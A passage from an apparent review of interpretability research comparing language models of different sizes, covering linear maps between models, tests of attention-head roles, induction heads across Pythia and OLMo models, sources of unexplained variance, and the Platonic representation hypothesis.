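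The regression pairs features by index without first matching them, so it treats feature 500 of one autoencoder as the counterpart of feature 500 of the other. Separately trained autoencoders list their features in unrelated orders, so the directions are paired more or less at random.

An error of 114 is also what one would expect from unrelated directions. If every direction has length 1, as is usual for autoencoders, the 2B's matrix has a total size of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. Regressing 16,384 unrelated rows on 3,584 columns explains about 3,584/16,384 of the squared size, or 22%, by chance. The expected error is then

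$$\sqrt{16384 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{3584}{16384}\right)} \approx 113$$

The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. Bello and colleagues don't give the scale of those entries, but if their typical size is 1, the same calculation gives an error of about 5,400. A typical entry in the real matrix is about 0.02. Bello and colleagues also cite the small error per entry, but this is about 0.019, almost as large as a typical entry.

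A fair control would shuffle the order of the 9B's features and refit. A proper test of the hypothesis would pair features that are active on the same tokens, fit the matrix on some of the pairs and measure the error on the rest. The published test provides no evidence for or against matching features, but the steering results in the same study don't depend on that test.

### What it takes to show that a head has a role

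Claims about mechanism are hard to establish even within one model. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Researchers often assign a head a role by combining three tests: whether disabling the head harms the answer, whether the requested task can be read from its activation, and whether restoring that activation in the same prompt repairs the harm. Quirke ran all three and added a harder test, moving the activation into a different prompt to see whether the requested operation moves with it.

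One head in Qwen2.5 7B seemed likely to play a role in adding times. Restoring its activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the harm from disabling it. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. But it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, so the activation had carried over general context rather than the operation.

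Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, but none cleanly transferred the operation. He ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. His method can also miss real effects. A vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task.

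The study doesn't compare model sizes, but it raises the standard of evidence for studies that do. Even if a head in Qwen3 14B and a head in Qwen3 32B both matter for subtraction, and a probe can decode the operation from both, that wouldn't be enough to show that they play the same role.

### Do types of head recur across sizes?

Some heads have simple jobs that researchers can recognise in any model. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If the text contained "A B" earlier and now contains "A", the head attends to the earlier "B".

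In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for both types in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The table combines his results with the number of layers in each model. Layer numbers start at 0, and the criterion for induction heads varied slightly between models.

| Model | Layers | Induction heads | Layer of strongest previous-token head | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 2 | 3 | 25% |
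| Pythia 410M | 24 | 11 | 5 | 21% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 3 | 3 | 19% |
| GPT-2 124M, retrained | 12 | 3–6 | 6 | 50% |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 3 | 11 | 69% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Both types of head appear in every model. The strongest previous-token head is at a similar relative depth in all three Pythia models but much deeper in the others. This fits the idea that a shared recipe leads to similar organisation across layers, though three models per group is a small sample.

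Both models can do induction, but their induction heads can't be matched one to one. Pythia 410M spreads the task over 11 heads, while Pythia 1B uses three, or six by a looser criterion. This mismatch is a reason to pool several source heads for each target head when mapping between the models.

To check that the induction heads matter, Xu disabled them and tested the models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero, but every model except GPT-2 had started at 4.8% or lower. OLMo 1B fell from 1.00% to 0.05%, or from 20 correct answers to one. In OLMoE, disabling random heads in the same layers also lowered accuracy, from 4.8% to 1.3%.

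Even models of the same size can use different heads for the same task. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times, changing only the random seed, and tested whether it could recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, the heads his method picked out were all in the first of eight layers. In the other five runs, they were all in the last three layers. So if models of two sizes use different heads for a task, the difference in size may not be the cause.

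Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads do recognisable specialised work across sizes. That figure partly reflects his method, because he classified only the top 21% of heads in each of these models. A separate calculation gave about 18% for Pythia 160M and 410M, but 26% for Pythia 1B, 5% for OLMo 1B and 27% for OLMoE. Xu concludes that the share isn't universal.

### What the unexplained variance could be

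Even the best map, from the 14B model to the 32B, missed 25% of the variance in the keys and 44% in the values when Heo and colleagues applied it to HellaSwag text. The unexplained variance could come from features that only the 32B has, which would limit what the two models share. It could also have less interesting causes, and the table gives a test for each one.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
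|---|---|---|
| Too little fitting text | Fit the map on more passages | R² on new text keeps rising |
| Information the source has outside the mapped heads | Add the source's hidden states to the inputs | R² on new text rises |
| A nonlinear relation | Train a linear and a nonlinear map in the same way | Only the nonlinear map predicts the missing part |
| Features only the target has | Probe the map's errors for specific concepts | A probe finds a concept there, but no probe finds it anywhere in the source |
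| Accidents of training | Map between two training runs of the target | The second run leaves about as much unexplained |
| Rounding | Run the target again at higher precision | Its activations change by about as much as the map's error |

For the 14B and 32B models, the nonlinear map of Heo and colleagues predicted this text worse than the linear one did. This is only weak evidence against a nonlinear relation, because they trained the nonlinear map only briefly.

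We would probably learn the most from repeating the target's training run, although this is expensive for a 32B model. Suppose a map from a second 32B model, trained from a different random start, left 35% of the value variance unexplained. Then the difference in size could explain at most 9 of the 44 unexplained percentage points. Without this comparison, we could easily mistake ordinary variation between training runs for features that the smaller model lacks.

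Little of the unexplained variation is true noise, because a network given the same text twice computes nearly the same activations. The apparent noise is mostly variation that doesn't affect the model's predictions. A researcher could measure the effect of this variation by removing it from one layer at a time and comparing the target model's next-token probabilities before and after.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

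Researchers also disagree about whether capable networks come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that they do. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), their hypothesis is that models' internal representations converge as the models grow and improve, even across architectures, tasks and kinds of data. The models would all come to represent the statistical structure of the world. Huh and colleagues named the idea after Plato, who held that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

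The main argument for the hypothesis is that images and texts both record the same world, so a network that models either one well should learn the same underlying structure. Similarity scores between image and language models rose with capability. If the hypothesis is right, linear maps between two sizes of one model family are an easy case of a much more general pattern.

Gröger and colleagues challenged this evidence by correcting for chance similarity. The agreement that remained was mainly on which inputs are nearest neighbours, not on overall geometry or even the distances between those neighbours. They call their weaker version of the hypothesis Aristotelian, because it concerns relations between things rather than one ideal form.

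Part of the contrast comes from the scores' different chance levels. For two unrelated models, the lists of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ inputs overlap by $k/(n-1)$ on average, however wide the models are. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%. The chance level for CKA rises with width. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global structure.

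Neither finding settles whether a linear map exists. If a line of evenly spaced points is bent into a circle with a small gap, nearly every point keeps its neighbours, but a linear map from position on the line to position on the circle has an R² of only 0.30. A linear map can also fit perfectly when neighbours change. For example, (1, 0) is nearer to (0, 0) than (0, 2) is, but if the target stretches the first coordinate tenfold, (0, 2) becomes the nearer point.

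The SVCCA result is the most relevant to linear maps, because SVCCA reduces each model to its main directions and compares them while allowing for any linear change of coordinates. The rise in SVCCA scores with model scale also largely disappeared after correction, which weakens the case that linear agreement between image and language models grows with scale. But agreement can be high without growing, and comparing two sizes of one language model on the same text is very different from comparing an image model with a language model.

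### Agreement within a family and between families

A linear map between two sizes of one model family may work because the models share a tokenizer, design, training data or recipe, so its success is weak evidence that all capable models learn the same features. The hypothesis of Bello and colleagues does not include that claim, and Chen and colleagues tested only pairs within families.

Results between families are therefore better evidence about universality. Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept most of their accuracy when transferred between the hidden states of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Yun and colleagues got a usable map for keys and values from Qwen3 4B to Ministral 3 14B. Heo and colleagues' maps from smaller Ministral models to the 14B model failed, so a shared family is neither necessary nor sufficient for a usable linear map.

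These studies used different texts, model versions and fitting methods, so they can't show how much agreement a shared family adds. A better comparison would map one target from several sources of similar size, some from its own family and some from others, using the same text and fitting method.

Most language models use similar architectures and learn from overlapping collections of web text, so even agreement between families wouldn't prove that the world itself forces models to learn the same features. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in architecture or only in training data. Xu's models include one rough example, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which trained on similar data. Only OLMoE divides its feed-forward layers into many separate networks and uses a few of them for each token. Both learned induction, but OLMo relies mainly on two very specialised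 heads and OLMoE on four less specialised ones.
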